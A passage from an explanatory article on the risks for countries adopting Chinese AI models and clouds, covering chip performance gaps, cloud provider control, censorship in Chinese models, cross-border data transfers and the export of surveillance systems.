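Chips are another constraint. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence adapted M3 to run on Zhenwu, a chip from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 86.36 on Nvidia chips and 73.08 on Zhenwu, according to the academy's *MiniMax-M3-Zhenwu-FlagOS*. This is only one test of an early version, and better software might close the gap, but it suggests that a country can't yet assume a model will work equally well on another supplier's chips. Humain has US approval to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, so it may end up relying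 on China for its next model and on the United States for the chips to run it.

**Renting a cloud** is much easier, but the provider keeps administrator access. The cloud region that BytePlus and Mobily are building in Riyadh will keep machines in Saudi Arabia, where Saudi courts and inspectors can reach them. An ASEAN company that uses computers in Nanning sends its data to China, where Chinese law applies. Since March 2024, China has let companies send foreign personal data back out of the country without a security review if they have not mixed it with Chinese data. But the user still can't keep the service running if the provider or the Chinese government decides to stop it.

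American cloud services carry the same risk. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after European sanctions. It restored them after Nayara went to court.

A hospital that buys a diagnostic machine with built-in AI needs few engineers, but it often can't inspect or retrain the model. The same may be true of the buyer of the Lao power-line system. A buyer can reduce its dependence on the supplier through a contract that guarantees copies of its own data, training for repair staff, and the right to keep using the software if the supplier leaves. A center acting for many small buyers could negotiate better terms than a single clinic, but it may not try very hard if it also represents the sellers.

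The Saudi deal benefited both sides. Humain got a strong model quickly, and MiniMax's shares rose as much as 11.3% the next day, though they closed up only 1.8%. Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund had invested in MiniMax's stock market listing in January, and the share price has since more than doubled. Neither MiniMax nor Humain has disclosed the price of the deal or how much of the training Saudi engineers did themselves, which would matter most for building capacity.

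### Censorship, surveillance and data

Chinese models are less likely than American ones to answer questions about Chinese politics. Basu warns that a Chinese company's model, wherever it runs, might censor content on subjects such as the right to protest. In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models, and the Chinese models refused to answer far more often. The US government's AI testing center reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so it isn't neutral, but its finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

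This matters little for a model that counts durians, but a lot for one used in schools, newsrooms or government chatbots. When a model's weights are open, users can correct some of it, as the American company Perplexity did in February 2025 when it released a version of a DeepSeek model retrained to answer such questions. A small education ministry probably won't have the staff to do this unless a center trains them, and a center run by the Chinese government seems unlikely to teach it.

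The evidence of problems with data is clearer. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' information abroad without their consent, including the text they typed, which went to Volcano Engine, the Chinese sister business of BytePlus. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending the typed text. The next month Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly because staff in China could access European users' data stored outside China. TikTok appealed. The case shows that anyone renting a Chinese cloud needs to know who can access the data as well as where the servers are.

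China's government says it never asks companies to collect or store data illegally. Critics answer that a 2017 Chinese law requires organizations to support intelligence work, so such a request could be legal. American law also lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. In 2018, Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for years. Both China and the African Union denied it.

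Surveillance depends partly on what recipient governments want to buy. In September 2025, leaked files showed that a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, had supplied internet censorship and monitoring systems to Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Myanmar, all of which belong to groupings on Xi's list. Chinese companies were not the only suppliers, since Amnesty International found that Pakistan's system also used American and French components. The leak does not involve the cooperation centers, and a crop-monitoring project would not need such systems. But Xi's "application" of AI in governance could include policing, and neither the speech nor the published material on Nanning rules that out. The main danger to people in those countries may be their own government's use of the technology, which an agreement that protects only the state's control over its data would not prevent.
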